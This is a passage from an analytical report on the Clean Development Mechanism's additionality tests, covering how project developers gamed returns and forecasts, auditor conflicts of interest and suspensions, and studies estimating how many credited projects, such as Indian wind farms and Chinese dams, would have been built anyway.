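A technology can also have a low share when most of its potential is already in use. Cames and colleagues give the example of a country that gets only 5% of its electricity from hydropower even though it has already dammed most of its suitable rivers. Another dam there would not be unusual, because companies have built hydropower wherever they could. Cames and colleagues considered measuring hydropower against the country's potential instead, but someone would then have to decide what counts as potential and pay for estimates covering many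 technologies.

A larger problem is that the formula covers every existing plant, including those built decades ago. Suppose a country has 1,000 power plants in the relevant size range. Twenty are wind farms, all built without credits in the past three years. Companies built 50 plants in total over those three years. Wind therefore makes up only 2% of all plants, far below the threshold, but 40% of new ones. The second figure is better evidence of what a company would choose today. Power plants last so long that a technology can dominate new investment for years before it reaches 20% of the total.

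Cames and colleagues recommend calculating both shares in such sectors and treating the technology as common practice if either share is high enough. This would have made the test much stricter for wind power, which was growing fast in China and India.

The requirement of more than three similar plants also lets widely used technologies pass in small markets. If a country has four aluminium smelters and three use the same technology, a fifth smelter with that technology passes, although 75% of its competitors use it. The first smelter in a country would pass whatever technology it used, because there would be nothing to compare it with. Under the 2011 guidelines, developers had to extend the comparison area to other countries if a technology was not specific to one country, but the Board removed this rule in 2012.

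The UNFCCC rules for the successor mechanism address most of these problems. A developer who finds fewer than three comparable plants must widen the area until there are at least three. Each methodology sets its own threshold and specifies whether to count all plants or only recent ones. The suggested thresholds are 3% of all plants or 10% of recent ones, and the maximums are 16% and 20% (20% and 25% in the least developed countries and small island states). If a wind power methodology counted all power plants and used the highest threshold allowed, the farm that passed the 2011 test with 17% would fail in most countries.

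But a threshold of 3% will also reject some projects that need credits. In a country with 200 power plants, six wind farms would make wind common practice, even if all six were on unusually good sites. This may be acceptable, because wrongly accepting a project harms the climate more than wrongly rejecting one.

### Why critics wanted to put this test first

Despite these faults, Cames and colleagues consider the common-practice test more objective than the investment and barrier tests, and want it used more widely. The other two depend on what a developer expects or intends, which an outsider can't observe, so a developer can lower a wind forecast by 5% without anyone noticing. The common-practice test counts existing plants, using public facts about a whole industry. A count of the AI companies that already take a particular safety measure would have the same advantage.

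The count also helps with a case that the investment test could not handle. If a state-owned company builds low-return wind farms to meet a quota, without credits, the count includes them regardless of their returns.

Developers manipulated the common-practice test by choosing the area, the size range and which differences counted. These choices are easier to police than a false forecast because anyone can read them in the PDD, and a regulator can make them in advance instead of leaving them to the developer. Cames and colleagues wanted each methodology to specify what counts as a different technology and what evidence a developer must provide. They also wanted to ban areas smaller than the host country.

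Both of the 2025 rulebooks follow this approach to some extent. Under the successor mechanism, the methodology sets the area, the size range and the threshold, and the developer applies them. The Gold Standard requires every methodology to include a table of objective technical characteristics for identifying similar projects. Bias is still possible under the successor mechanism, because project developers can propose methodologies. But its supervisory body has to examine those choices only once for each methodology, not for every project.

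Even with careful rules, the count can't show whether a particular project needs credits. A new and highly profitable technology is rare at first, so companies that adopt it early would pass. A common technology may still not be viable for a company on a poor site. The test is therefore much more useful for casting doubt on a developer's claim to need credits than for confirming it.

Developers reached the common-practice test only after making their case in the investment or barrier test. International Rivers proposed that it should "be the first step in the additionality tool rather than the last", and Cames and colleagues present this as a further option for reform. Developers would then have to discuss openly how common their technology was before presenting their own calculations, instead of adding a few vague arguments at the end.

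Putting the common-practice test first would not by itself change which projects qualify, because they must pass both tests either way, but it might affect how carefully auditors check them. An auditor who has just accepted 20 pages of financial analysis may well treat a final credibility check as a formality, while one who has just read that 40 of a country's 70 power plants are wind farms will probably be more sceptical of a claim that wind is unprofitable. It would also save work, since a count takes less effort than an investment analysis and projects that failed the count wouldn't need one.

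In a cover note to the successor mechanism's draft rules, the UNFCCC still describes the common-practice count as a complement to the investment or barrier test, much as the Board did in the first version of the Clean Development Mechanism tool in 2004. The Gold Standard, by contrast, lets small projects skip the investment and barrier tests if they use a technology that a methodology classifies as nascent. It counts these projects as additional because the technology is so rare.

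## Could auditors and the Board catch the gaming?

Once an auditor had approved a PDD, the Board registered the project automatically unless at least three of its members asked for a review. According to Chen and colleagues, applications averaged more than 700 a year. The Board could hardly study every wind forecast itself, so it relied mainly on the auditors to catch false ones.

### Who paid the auditors

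The developer chose and paid the auditor. Schneider reports that in 2007 the audit of a large project cost between €6,000 and €15,000, including the site visit, and that prices had dropped considerably as competition grew. Some audit reports mention only a few days' work. An auditor who spent longer questioning a forecast earned less from the job and might lose the next one to a rival who asked fewer questions.

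Developers had even more reason to care about speed than about price. From April 2007 they could earn credits only for emission cuts made after registration. Our invented wind farm earns CNY 9.45m a year from credits, so once it is running, each month it waits for registration costs it about CNY 0.8m. That is more than five times the highest audit fee (at roughly ten yuan to the euro), so the developer would gladly pay extra for a quick audit, though not for a thorough one.

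Developers could also approach several auditors before signing a contract. One developer reported that two auditors had turned his project down before a third approved it. At least one auditor made its final payment depend on the project's registration, which gave it a direct stake in the result. Another complained at a workshop that developers whose projects failed increasingly refused to pay, and that suing them was slow and expensive in many countries.

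In 2007 auditors also had no detailed official instructions on what to check. They had a voluntary manual that some of them had written with support from the World Bank and the International Emissions Trading Association. Few of its questions required auditors to judge whether an assumption was credible, and auditors could report no problem without saying what they had examined. One auditor admitted to Schneider that all of them tended to write less than they could, because mentioning a problem they had already resolved might prompt the Board to open a review.

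The corrections that auditors demanded seldom concerned additionality. About 35% of the demands that Schneider analysed concerned formalities, such as a missing letter or a badly completed table. The number of more substantial demands ranged from 1.7 per project at one auditor to 5.2 at another. Some auditors approved projects that had started before 2000, the earliest date the rules allowed, so they were unlikely to notice that someone had lowered a wind forecast by 5%.

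Auditors could have other conflicts of interest. The rules let them help develop or finance CDM projects if they showed that this did not affect their judgement. The CDM Accreditation Panel (2009), which advised the Board on auditors, considered banning such work. It thought a ban would eliminate all risks to independence but drive experienced firms out of auditing. It was too optimistic about independence, because the developer would still have chosen and paid the auditor.

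### How often the Board said no

The Board gave applications little scrutiny at first. Until the end of 2005 its members had to assess each project themselves, with hardly any staff. In 2006 the Board set up a team to read the applications, and in 2007 the UNFCCC secretariat began to assess them too. The share of projects under review doubled in 2006, and the share rejected quadrupled. In early 2007 the Board reviewed about 18% of applications and rejected half of those.

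By October 2007, the Board had registered 803 projects and rejected 36, or 4.3% of the total. Schneider considers it unlikely that applications had got worse, so the rise in rejections probably means that the Board had become stricter. The rejection rate can't show how many ordinary projects got through. It also leaves out projects that auditors turned away or developers abandoned, so it understates how many the checks stopped.

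Rejection rates varied a good deal between auditors. The Board had turned down two of the 15 projects that AENOR approved, but only two of the 183 that the German firm TÜV SÜD approved. To some extent, auditors who demanded more corrections had fewer rejections, which suggests that thoroughness helped prevent them. But auditors worked in different countries and the Board was not always consistent, which could also explain some of the variation.

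Schneider's employer, the Öko-Institut, later rated auditors by how often the Board found fault with projects they had approved. When the institute published its first rating in 2009, it quoted Schneider as saying that auditing "remains seriously deficient". Schneider and Mohr published a second rating a year later, *2010 Rating of Designated Operational Entities (DOEs)*. According to the Öko-Institut's *Climate assessors under scrutiny*, only 36% of the proposals were documented well enough for automatic registration, and many failed because they did not demonstrate additionality.

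The Board was therefore catching many problems that auditors had missed or let pass. It is unclear how many of these were gaming, since a missing document can delay an application as easily as a false forecast can.

### Why the Board suspended its largest auditors

The Board could also punish the auditors. In 2006 it ordered spot checks of three, which revealed serious failings and raised doubts about their competence. It demanded improvements but suspended none of the three. Another auditor told Schneider that this had sent a bad signal to the market.

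The Board became tougher in late 2008, and within a year and a half it had suspended the three firms that led the market in 2007. The first was DNV of Norway, which had audited close to half of all registered projects. The CDM Executive Board's *List of non-conformities of DNV* (2008) describes poorly organised internal audits and a lack of evidence that the named experts had contributed to the work. In one case, the person who signed off a project was not qualified to do so.

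The Board also suspended the auditor SGS United Kingdom in September 2009. SGS had verified almost half of the emission cuts registered under the CDM, according to Recharge's *SGS hopes to make quick return to CDM market* (2009). The Board had noticed that SGS submitted contradictory information about one project, though it did not think this had affected the number of credits issued. Inspectors then found that the firm's internal reviewers were missing faults in draft reports, and that it had approved staff on "anecdotal evidences" of their competence, according to the CDM Executive Board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of Non-Conformities and Identified Corrective Actions* (2009).

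These were failures of staffing and procedure, and the inspectors did not accuse either firm of knowingly approving a non-additional project. The case against TÜV SÜD, which the Board suspended in March 2010, was more serious. Inspectors reviewed projects the firm had withdrawn and concluded that it had approved some of them despite its own concerns about additionality. The Board wrote in *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension* that this cast doubt on the firm's ability to give an opinion free of "undue pressure". It also objected that TÜV SÜD treated three months' experience in a technical field as sufficient.

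TÜV SÜD had one of the lowest rejection rates in 2007, so a good record with the Board did not guarantee that an auditor was independent. In the cases the inspectors described, TÜV SÜD had seen the problem and approved the projects anyway, which more training or a better manual would not have prevented.

The suspensions were short. DNV was reinstated by February 2009, according to SWZ|Maritime's *DNV's CDM accreditation reinstated* (2009), and the Board readmitted SGS in early December 2009, as the research organisation IISD (2009) reported. Suspended auditors could continue much of their work under existing contracts but could not submit new projects. The analyst Alessandro Vitelli points out in Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors* that credits checked by other firms would take the place of TÜV SÜD's in the queue. The Board later decided to partially suspend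 another auditor, JACO, in nine sectors, according to the CDM Executive Board's *Modalities of the Suspension*.

Suspension still hurt an auditor that depended on new business, but the risk of it was modest. According to a summary of the 2010 rating published by the Brazilian environmental group Pick-upau, an auditor could wrongly approve the additionality of nearly two thirds of its projects before triggering a spot check.

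The small number of auditors also limited how tough the Board could be. In late 2008 some sectors had three accredited auditors or fewer, and the shortage caused long delays in issuing credits. After the Board accredited more firms in 2009, the Accreditation Panel thought it could suspend one or two and still leave developers enough to choose from. Having more auditors made the threat of suspension more credible, but it also made it easier for developers to shop around.

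### Better documents, same choices

Audit reports became more thorough along with the PDDs. In more than 80% of the reports in the later sample that Cames and colleagues reviewed, the auditor confirmed checking at least some of the main assumptions, often against contracts or other documents. The samples are small, with 31 projects in the earlier one and 29 in the later, but the rise in detailed PDDs from less than half to over 80% is unlikely to be chance.

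An auditor can check a figure against a document without learning how the developer chose the document. Suppose the developer of our wind farm commissions three wind studies, which forecast 105,000, 110,000 and 115,000 MWh a year. With the other inputs unchanged, the farm would return 6.7%, 7.6% or 8.4%. The developer submits the lowest forecast. The auditor confirms that the spreadsheet matches the study and that a reputable firm wrote the study, and a reader who repeats the calculation also gets 6.7%. The file contains no errors, but the farm would have failed the investment test with the highest forecast.

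To catch this, the auditor would have to know that the other studies exist. He or she might learn of them from the loan file, if there is a loan.

### Did developers report more honest returns?

Chen and colleagues looked for signs of under-reporting in the projects' returns. They started with 5,790 projects from 2005 to 2012, kept those in eight countries (Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and Thailand), and dropped any with incomplete data or a negative return. Of the 2,067 that remained, two-thirds were Chinese and more than 84% were for renewable energy. The Board had registered 1,954 of them and rejected 93, and developers had withdrawn the other 20.

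The average return without credits was 7.6%, against an average benchmark of 10.7%. Most projects' returns were 1 to 3 percentage points below their benchmark. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers aimed for this range so their projects would still pass if an auditor corrected the return upwards. With credit income included, many returns were just above the benchmark.

Honest developers could have produced this pattern, like the clustering of Chinese wind farms just above 8%, by dropping projects that would not pay even with credits. Credits added a median of 3.7 points, so a gap of 1 to 3 points is about what we would expect.

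In the paper's main test, developers with more to gain from credits reported lower returns than developers of otherwise similar projects. For each extra point of return that credits added, the reported return was 0.285 points lower in 2005–2007 and 0.244 points lower in 2008–2012. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger rewards tempted developers to understate their returns, and that the Board's reforms of 2007 and 2008 reduced the temptation or the opportunity to do so.

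But this pattern, too, can arise without any lying. If the benchmark is 8% and three projects have true returns of 7%, 5% and 2%, their developers will go ahead only if credits add at least 1, 3 and 6 percentage points respectively. Among projects that apply, those with lower returns will therefore tend to gain more from credits, which is how the CDM was supposed to work.

Chen and colleagues concede that less profitable projects are more likely to apply, but argue that their controls for country, technology and year make this a less likely explanation. The controls help account for differences between Indian biomass plants and Chinese wind farms, for example, but they don't help much in comparing two Chinese wind farms from the same year, because the one on the poorer site still needs more revenue from credits.

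Arithmetic adds to the effect, because the same credit income raises a project's return by more when its other income is lower. If our wind farm earned CNY 25m a year before credits instead of CNY 37m, the credits would raise its return by 3.6 points instead of 3.1. The evidence is therefore compatible with widespread under-reporting but can't establish it. A better test would compare the forecasts in PDDs with what the plants later produced and earned.

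The improvement after 2007 is also small. In the early period, the coefficient implies that a project with the average gain of 5.2 points has a return 1.5 points lower than a similar project with no gain. In the later period, the coefficient implies a return 1.3 points lower. The 0.2-point difference is far smaller than the 1.8 points by which a 10% error in revenue changes our wind farm's return. The early figure also comes from only 217 projects, compared with 1,849 for the later one.

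When Chen and colleagues analysed both periods together, they found a larger and statistically significant difference of 0.131. But 2008 is an early year in that analysis, according to its note, and a late one in the other comparison. This matters because the sample has more projects from 2008 than from the three previous years combined. Credit prices and the mix of projects were also changing, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement was due to the reforms.

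### Did better auditors make a difference?

Most auditors were engineering firms, which may know less about finance than about engineering. Chen and colleagues therefore expected auditors affiliated with the Big Four accounting firms to be better at spotting a doubtful return. Projects these auditors checked reported returns about 0.45 points higher than similar projects. But they audited only 1.3% of the sample, fewer than 30 projects, and none before 2008. Developers with sound figures may also have been more willing to hire accountants.

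Auditors that the Board later sanctioned had checked 12.6% of the projects. On average, these projects reported much the same returns as the others, but they reported lower returns where credits were worth a lot. For a project whose return rose by 10 percentage points with credits, the estimates imply a reported return about 0.7 points lower if a sanctioned auditor checked it. This fits the idea that weak auditing mattered most where developers had most to gain, though the Board suspended DNV and SGS for reasons that had little to do with financial analysis.

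Chen and colleagues also found that projects in more developed host countries had higher reported returns and a weaker link between large gains and low returns. They attribute this to stronger institutions, which they measured by combining income per head, carbon emissions per head and a United Nations ranking of human development. None of these measures how well a country supervises auditors. The analysis also controls for each country separately, so the result depends on changes within the eight countries over a few years. China, for example, was getting richer during that time for many other reasons.

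### Rejecting projects that needed the credits

Stricter checks could also stop projects that deserved to pass. Chen and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis by Carmichael, Lea and Balatbat, who found that because future income is uncertain, relying on the reported return can lead to wrongful rejections as well as wrongful approvals. A project whose developer honestly forecasts a return of 8.2% fails at a benchmark of 8%, even if the plant ends up earning 6%.

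The Board's inconsistent decisions made this worse. Schneider describes cement projects that raised the share of additives in the product. The Board registered several, then rejected many similar ones, so either the early approvals or the later rejections were probably wrong. Some of the Chinese wind farms that the Board rejected over their tariffs may also have needed credits, since the reason for rejection was a missing assessment.

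Unpredictable rejections do most harm to the projects the CDM was meant to support. At CNY 50 per credit, our wind farm returns 8.3% with credits. If the developer sees a one-in-four chance of rejection, the expected credit income falls by a quarter and the return drops to 7.9%. A developer who needs 8% will give up, while one who would build the farm anyway has little to lose by applying. An inconsistent Board can therefore receive fewer applications from projects that are additional, even if its individual decisions are no worse than before.

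More careful audits would have cost large projects little. If credits sell for €10, tripling the highest fee to €45,000 would take less than 5% of our wind farm's credit income for one year, but 90% for a project that earns only 5,000 credits a year. Schneider proposed that the UNFCCC secretariat choose the auditors and pay them from the charge the CDM already levied on credits. This would have spared small projects the upfront cost and, more importantly, stopped developers from picking their own auditor.

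## How many approved projects would have been built anyway?

Estimates of the share of credits that went to non-additional projects range from about a sixth to nearly three-quarters. Researchers have read project documents, screened credits for warning signs, compared projects with similar ones that received no credits, and modelled how companies decide to apply. They looked at different projects and did not always define "non-additional" the same way, so it makes no sense to average their figures.

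### Judging projects from their documents

Schneider estimated in 2007 that additionality was unlikely or questionable for about 40% of registered projects. These projects accounted for only about 20% of credits, so the average doubtful project earned less than half as many credits as the average sound one.

A review of documents mainly measures how well developers argued their case. Schneider's 40% figure is therefore good evidence that the Board approved many projects without adequate proof, but weaker evidence that 40% would have gone ahead anyway.

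Nine years later Cames and colleagues published much higher figures. They judged that 85% of the projects they covered, and 73% of the credits those projects could earn up to 2020, had a low likelihood of being both additional and not over-credited. They calculated these figures by rating whole project types, such as wind power or industrial gas, and adding up the projects and potential credits in each.

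Suppose a hypothetical group of 100 projects contains 80 wind farms and 20 projects that destroy industrial gas. If wind power is rated low and industrial gas high, the headline figure is 80%, even if 30 of the wind farms did need the credits, because a rating by type can't identify them. The 85% figure is a judgement about the types of projects in the CDM, and nobody has shown project by project that 85% would have been built anyway.

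The rating also combines two conditions: whether a project is additional and whether it is over-credited. A project that needed the credits but received 100 of them for saving 80 tonnes is additional but over-credited, so it can also get a low rating. INFRAS, one of the institutes behind the study, reports the result on its web page *Clean Development Mechanism* as showing that about eight in ten projects would most probably have gone ahead without the CDM. This claim is stronger than the rating supports.

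### Screening credits for warning signs

Kuriyama and Koakutsu (2016), in *Quantitative Assessment of Certified Emission Reductions from Non-additional CDM projects*, screened all 1,642 million credits that the Board had issued by December 2015. They flagged a credit if its project met any of three criteria:

- the return with credits was less than 3 percentage points above the benchmark;
- the project was a wind farm or hydropower plant in China or India, or, in any country, a power plant switching to natural gas or a steelworks recovering waste heat;
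- the project kept earning credits after their market price had fallen well below the price the developer had assumed.

At least one criterion applied to 34% of the credits, and all three applied to 17%. Kuriyama and Koakutsu describe 34% as the maximum share of credits that came from projects with doubtful additionality.

The first criterion is supposed to find projects for which credits made little difference, but it compares the return with credits to the benchmark instead of to the return without them. Our invented wind farm returns 6.7% without credits and 9.8% with them, against a benchmark of 8%. This is what an additional project should look like, yet the criterion flags it because 9.8% is only 1.8 points above the benchmark. It would also flag a project whose return rose from 2% to 9% because of credits.

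The second criterion assumes the answer for whole project types, much as Cames and colleagues did. The third confuses the decision to build with the decision to keep running. Once our wind farm is standing, it earns CNY 52.5m a year from power and costs CNY 15.5m to run. The owner will keep it going even if credits become worthless, and this is just as true of an owner who would never have built it without them. Kuriyama and Koakutsu acknowledge the problem in a footnote but flag such projects anyway. (Their formal definition of this criterion asks for a price difference of less than $3, though their reasoning only makes sense for a larger one.)

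The 34% is best read as a rough measure of the share of credits that came from project types and financial situations other researchers had already questioned. It isn't a true maximum, because the screen accepts the returns stated in the PDDs. A project outside the listed types could therefore meet none of the three criteria if its developer had understated the return.

### Indian wind farms with and without credits

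In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (2025), Calel, Colmer and colleagues reasoned that if somebody built a mediocre wind farm without credits, a better one in the same place and year would not have needed credits either. This let them avoid using the financial figures in project design documents (PDDs).

They assembled data on 1,346 Indian wind farms completed between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 were registered to sell credits. A credited farm counts as the better investment if an uncredited one from the same state and year is no better on any of three measures:

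- **Size.** A larger farm spreads its fixed planning costs over more turbines.
- **Wind.** A windier site produces more power from the same turbines. The researchers estimated output from hourly weather data, assuming the same turbine model everywhere so that no farm gained or lost from its developer's choice of equipment.
- **Distance to the grid.** A farm close to a substation needs less cable and loses less power on the way.

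The comparison is limited to wind farms from the same state and year because Indian states set the price of wind power, and farms of the same age faced similar taxes and maintenance costs.

Let V be the value of a farm without credits and R the lowest value at which a developer will build. The argument then has three steps:

V(uncredited farm) ≥ R, because somebody built it

V(credited farm) ≥ V(uncredited farm), because it is at least as good on all three measures

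V(credited farm) ≥ R, so somebody would have built this one too

The researchers never need to calculate V or R. The investment test requires both, as a return and a benchmark, and developers had some freedom to choose each.

In Jangi, Gujarat, for example, a developer completed a 91.8 MW wind farm with CDM credits in 2011. The same year, another wind farm went up without credits ten miles away in Surajbari. It had a capacity of only 7.5 MW, its expected output per megawatt was about 5% lower, and its substation was three miles further away. If Surajbari was worth building without credits, Jangi almost certainly was too.

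Calel and colleagues found such a match for 257 of the 476 credited farms, or 54%. These farms account for about 27 million of an estimated 53 million credits for Indian wind power, or 52%. The researchers had to estimate credits for about half of the farms, mostly small ones, but excluding all the farms with estimated credits gives nearly the same share.

They call 52% a minimum, because the method can miss a farm that didn't need credits. A huge farm on a windy site escapes if every uncredited farm in its state that year happened to be slightly closer to a substation. But it is a minimum only if the farms being compared differ in no other important way. The result shrinks considerably when the researchers make the comparison stricter:

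| Comparison | Credited farms flagged | Their credits (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Same state and year | 54% | 27.0 |
| Only developers with an earlier CDM wind farm | 34% | 17.5 |
| Two weaker uncredited farms required instead of one | 31% | 14.4 |
| Same district and year | 30% | 12.8 |
| Same turbine manufacturer | 27% | 6.5 |
| Same village and year | 13% | 4.2 |
| Counting only the capacity of the next-largest weaker farm | 54% | 8.3 |

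Some of the decline occurs because many villages have no uncredited wind farm to compare with, so their credited farms can't be flagged however profitable they are. The other farms may therefore not have needed credits either, but the lower figures do show that the 52% estimate depends on treating a whole state as one market. Most of the 52% also depends on comparing farms of different sizes, since Calel and colleagues could flag just 10% when they compared only farms of almost equal capacity.

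The most questionable assumption is that all developers want the same return. A textile company might build a few turbines to use a tax break or secure its own power supply, and accept a return that a specialist wind company would refuse, so its small farm would be poor evidence of what the specialist would have done. The comparison among developers with CDM experience reduces this problem and still flags a third of the farms.

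Some developers may also have built wind farms in the hope of credits that never came. The researchers traced 124 unsuccessful CDM applications to farms that were built anyway, and they take this as proof that those farms didn't need credits. That conclusion is too strong, because a developer who has already paid for the turbines when an application fails will probably finish building. These farms appear to be in the comparison group, and none of the checks in the article's main list removes them. But they are only 124 of the 870 uncredited farms, so they are unlikely to explain most of the result.

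One test supports the method. About 200 approved applications had no matching wind farm in the data, possibly because the developers abandoned the projects. If so, the projects were unattractive even with credits, and the method should rarely flag them. It would have flagged 6.8% of them, compared with 54% of the farms that developers built.

### Would a lottery have done better?

Calel and colleagues also compared the Board's choices with 100,000 random draws, each of which gave credits to as many wind farms per year as the Board had registered. About two-thirds of the draws included fewer flagged farms than the Board's choices did, and in 99.6% of the draws, fewer credits went to flagged farms than under the Board's choices.

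The first result is close to what we would expect if the Board had chosen at random. The second is much worse for the CDM and mostly reflects farm size, because large farms earn more credits and are also more likely to be better than some uncredited neighbour. Applying costs about the same for small and large farms, so large farms had more reason to apply. A lottery open to every wind farm removes this difference in who applies as well as the Board's judgement, so it is a rather hard standard for judging the Board alone.

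The researchers put more blame on the Indian authorities, who had to approve each project before it went to the Board. These authorities wanted big wind farms on good sites to help India develop. The researchers quote the 2008 US diplomatic cable about the Mumbai seminar, in which R K Sethi, a senior official of India's CDM authority who also chaired the Board, admits that the authority "takes the 'project developer at his word'" on additionality.

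If buyers used all the flagged credits to emit more, global emissions rose by about 27 million tonnes. Credited farms could have offset this increase by helping to establish an industry that then built more wind farms without credits. Calel and colleagues calculate that each credit for an unflagged farm would have had to represent a saving of 2.12 tonnes instead of one. Those farms would then have to be responsible for half of India's uncredited wind capacity, which is possible but seems unlikely.

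Their estimate for the whole CDM, 6.1 billion extra tonnes, deserves little weight. They applied the result for Indian wind farms to every project type, and to the 10.65 billion credits that forecasters expected by 2030. The Board had issued fewer than 2.5 billion by November 2025, so non-additional projects can't have added anywhere near 6.1 billion tonnes.

### Chinese factories that sold credits and grew

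In *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets*, Chen, Ryan and Xu (2024) studied Chinese manufacturers that recovered waste heat, switched fuels or made their processes more efficient. (This is not the Chen who led the accounting study of reported returns.) These companies are harder to compare than wind farms, which all make the same product. The researchers linked CDM applications to government data on companies' fuel use, and matched each applicant with companies that had similar emissions beforehand but never applied.

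Companies had forecast in their applications that the average project would cut emissions by about 20%. In the four years after the projects started, emissions at companies with registered projects instead rose by 49% relative to the matched companies. Emissions rose by 25% at companies that proposed a project but never registered it. In both groups, output grew while emissions per unit of output stayed flat.

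The credits caused only part of the 49%. A company that expects to sell more has good reason to invest in new equipment, so growing companies were more likely to propose a project. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a model in which each company knows its own growth prospects and the true cost of its project, while the Board sees only a rough signal of the cost. In the 2025 version of the paper, they attribute 35 of the 49 points to this selection and 14 to the projects themselves, which made companies more efficient and so helped them expand. The 2024 draft put the split at 40 and 9, so the split depends on how they set up the model.

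A project can be additional without lowering emissions. A factory might install an efficient boiler only because of the credits, which makes the project additional, and then use its lower costs to produce and emit more. The comparison of companies can't show how much of the growth came from taking business from competitors, whose emissions would then have fallen. *Paying to Pollute* (2025), the researchers' summary for general readers, puts the climate damage at $89 per tonne, compared with gains of $7 for the Chinese companies and $14 for European buyers.

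The same model, in the 2024 draft, gives an estimate that 36% of registered companies did not need the credits to invest. The Board tried to keep such companies out. A stated return one standard deviation higher, for example 23% instead of 15%, made registration less likely by 4 to 7 percentage points (the draft gives both figures). Most of the screening happened before the Board saw a project. Only 64% of proposals reached the application stage, and the Board registered 95% of those.

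But the screening also kept many companies that needed the credits from getting them. According to the model, 44% of these companies never applied, because an application was expensive and might fail, and the Board or the auditors rejected 39% of those that did. For every 1,000 companies that needed credits, about 340 would have got them, along with roughly 190 companies that did not need them.

Raising the standard would hardly have helped. When the researchers made the Board in their model stricter, the share of credits going to companies that didn't need them stayed at around 30%, because the tougher rule discouraged companies that needed credits and companies that didn't in similar proportions. Lowering the return at which a project fails the investment test would therefore do little to repair the test. This result depends on how poor the Board's information is in the model, and better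 information might separate the two kinds of company, which a stricter threshold can't do.

Jaraitė, Kurtyka and Ollivier (2022), cited by Chen, Ryan and Xu, estimate that Indian companies with CDM projects also increased their emissions. Liu and Martin (2016) checked for a simple form of free-riding, in which companies whose emissions are already falling apply for credits and carry on as before. In a comparison covering more than 600 Indian industrial projects, they found no sign of this after accounting for company size and industry.

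### Dams that governments wanted anyway

Matching works badly for large dams because every river is different and few dams have a close equivalent. In *Hydropower in the CDM*, Haya and Parekh (2011) asked instead who decides to build a dam and whether credits could change that decision. The answer matters for the CDM as a whole because hydropower was its most common project type in September 2011, with just over 1,000 registered projects, 78% of them in China and India.

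China planned to double its hydropower capacity, from about 150 GW in 2007 to 300 GW in 2020. It wanted to rely less on coal, which supplied 78% of its grid power in 2009 and was getting more expensive. Local governments also wanted dams, because reliable power attracts industry. The largest projects went to five state-owned companies, which could borrow cheaply from state-owned banks and sold most of their power to two state-owned grid companies. The government also set the tariff for each dam, so it could make a project profitable if it wanted it built.

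As with Chinese wind farms, a low stated return is therefore a poor guide to whether a dam will be built. Haya and Parekh consider it highly unlikely that credits led to additional hydropower in China, because the credits changed returns only slightly and the government's interest in dams was a much stronger influence.

India also chose its large dams through government planning. Officials mapped the country's rivers, ranked the possible sites, and assigned them to central, state or private developers. They considered irrigation, flood control, the displacement of villagers and the need for power at peak hours. The five-year plan for 2007 to 2012 called for another 16.5 GW. Neither that plan nor the hydropower plan for the next five years mentioned credits as a factor in these decisions.

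India's tariff rules for hydropower made the investment test almost meaningless. Regulators set each dam's tariff to cover its costs and give the owners an agreed return on equity, typically 14% or 15.5%. If construction cost more than expected, the tariff went up. A test comparing that return with a benchmark would therefore pass nearly every dam or nearly none, depending on the benchmark, whether the site was good or bad.

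A dam may also have benefits that do not appear in the calculation. Almost half of the world's hydropower plants with dams higher than 15 metres have another purpose, such as irrigation, but CDM developers did not usually put a value on that benefit.

Governments sometimes miss their own targets, as China did for hydropower approvals in one five-year plan. Haya and Parekh trace that shortfall to a conflict between developers and officials worried about environmental damage. More money can sometimes rescue a delayed project, but credits would not have settled this conflict.

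They acknowledge that credits may have led to some dams being built earlier. Suppose a dam sells credits for ten years, and the government would have built it two years later without them. Only the first two years of emission cuts are additional, so four-fifths of the credits are not. The CDM had no way to register a project for only its additional years.

Haya and Parekh wanted to exclude large dams from the CDM in all countries. Small dams have less political support and more private developers, so financial returns are a better guide to whether they get built. Even so, Haya and Parekh would have admitted small dams only where hardly any were being built. Their argument about how China and India made decisions is persuasive, but they don't estimate what percentage of dams would have been built anyway.

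### Projects that earn nothing except credits

Landfill gas flaring, or burning off the methane, is at the other extreme. Credits are the only income, as with the chemical plant that destroys its waste gas, so an operator is unlikely to install a flare without credits unless a law or a safety risk requires it.

A fall in credit prices can help show whether a project depends on credit revenue. Suppose a flare costs $100,000 a year to run and earns 50,000 credits. At $10 per credit the operator takes in $500,000, but at $0.50 the operator takes in only $25,000 and loses $75,000 by keeping the flare on. If the flare keeps burning, the operator probably has another source of money, perhaps a long-term contract at the old price. This check doesn't work for wind farms, which keep selling power whatever the credit price.

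Industrial gas projects are similar, and Kuriyama and Koakutsu, like Cames and colleagues, regard them as generally additional. But that did not make their credits sound. Calel and colleagues cite earlier research on HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas and a by-product of making some refrigerants. Chinese factories ran overtime to produce more of it, because credits for destroying the gas were worth much more than the refrigerant. The credits caused the factories to destroy the gas, but some of that gas would not have been made without them.

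### Why the totals differ so much

Industrial gas also explains much of the disagreement between the overall estimates.

| Source | Projects covered | Non-additional or doubtful | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider | Registered by 2007 | 40% of projects, 20% of credits | Review of documents |
| Cames and colleagues | Potential credits up to 2020 | 85% of projects, 73% of credits (includes over-crediting) | Rating of project types |
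| Kuriyama and Koakutsu | Credits issued by 2015 | 17% to 34% of credits | Three warning signs |
| Calel and colleagues | Indian wind farms | At least 54% of farms, 52% of credits | Comparison with uncredited farms |
| Chen, Ryan and Xu | Chinese manufacturers | 36% of companies, about 30% of credits | Model of applications and screening |

Industrial gas projects had earned about 835 million credits by the end of 2015, or 51% of the total. Because these projects were few but very large, they lower any estimate based on credits but hardly affect one based on projects. Kuriyama and Koakutsu flagged 34% of all credits, but about 70% of those from other types of project. That is close to the 73% reported by Cames and colleagues, who studied a later period, when wind and hydropower mattered more.

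The answer therefore depends heavily on the type of project. If all industrial gas credits were additional and half of the other credits were not, about 25% of all CDM credits up to 2015 would be non-additional. Half is a guess, but it is in line with the Indian wind study and higher than the model's figure for Chinese manufacturers. For large dams in China and India, the non-additional share was probably well above half.

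### The industry's reply

The International Emissions Trading Association (IETA) rejected the conclusions of the 2016 study by Cames and colleagues. In an open letter to two of its authors, IETA (2017) made eight objections, several of which concern the future of carbon markets more than the CDM's record.

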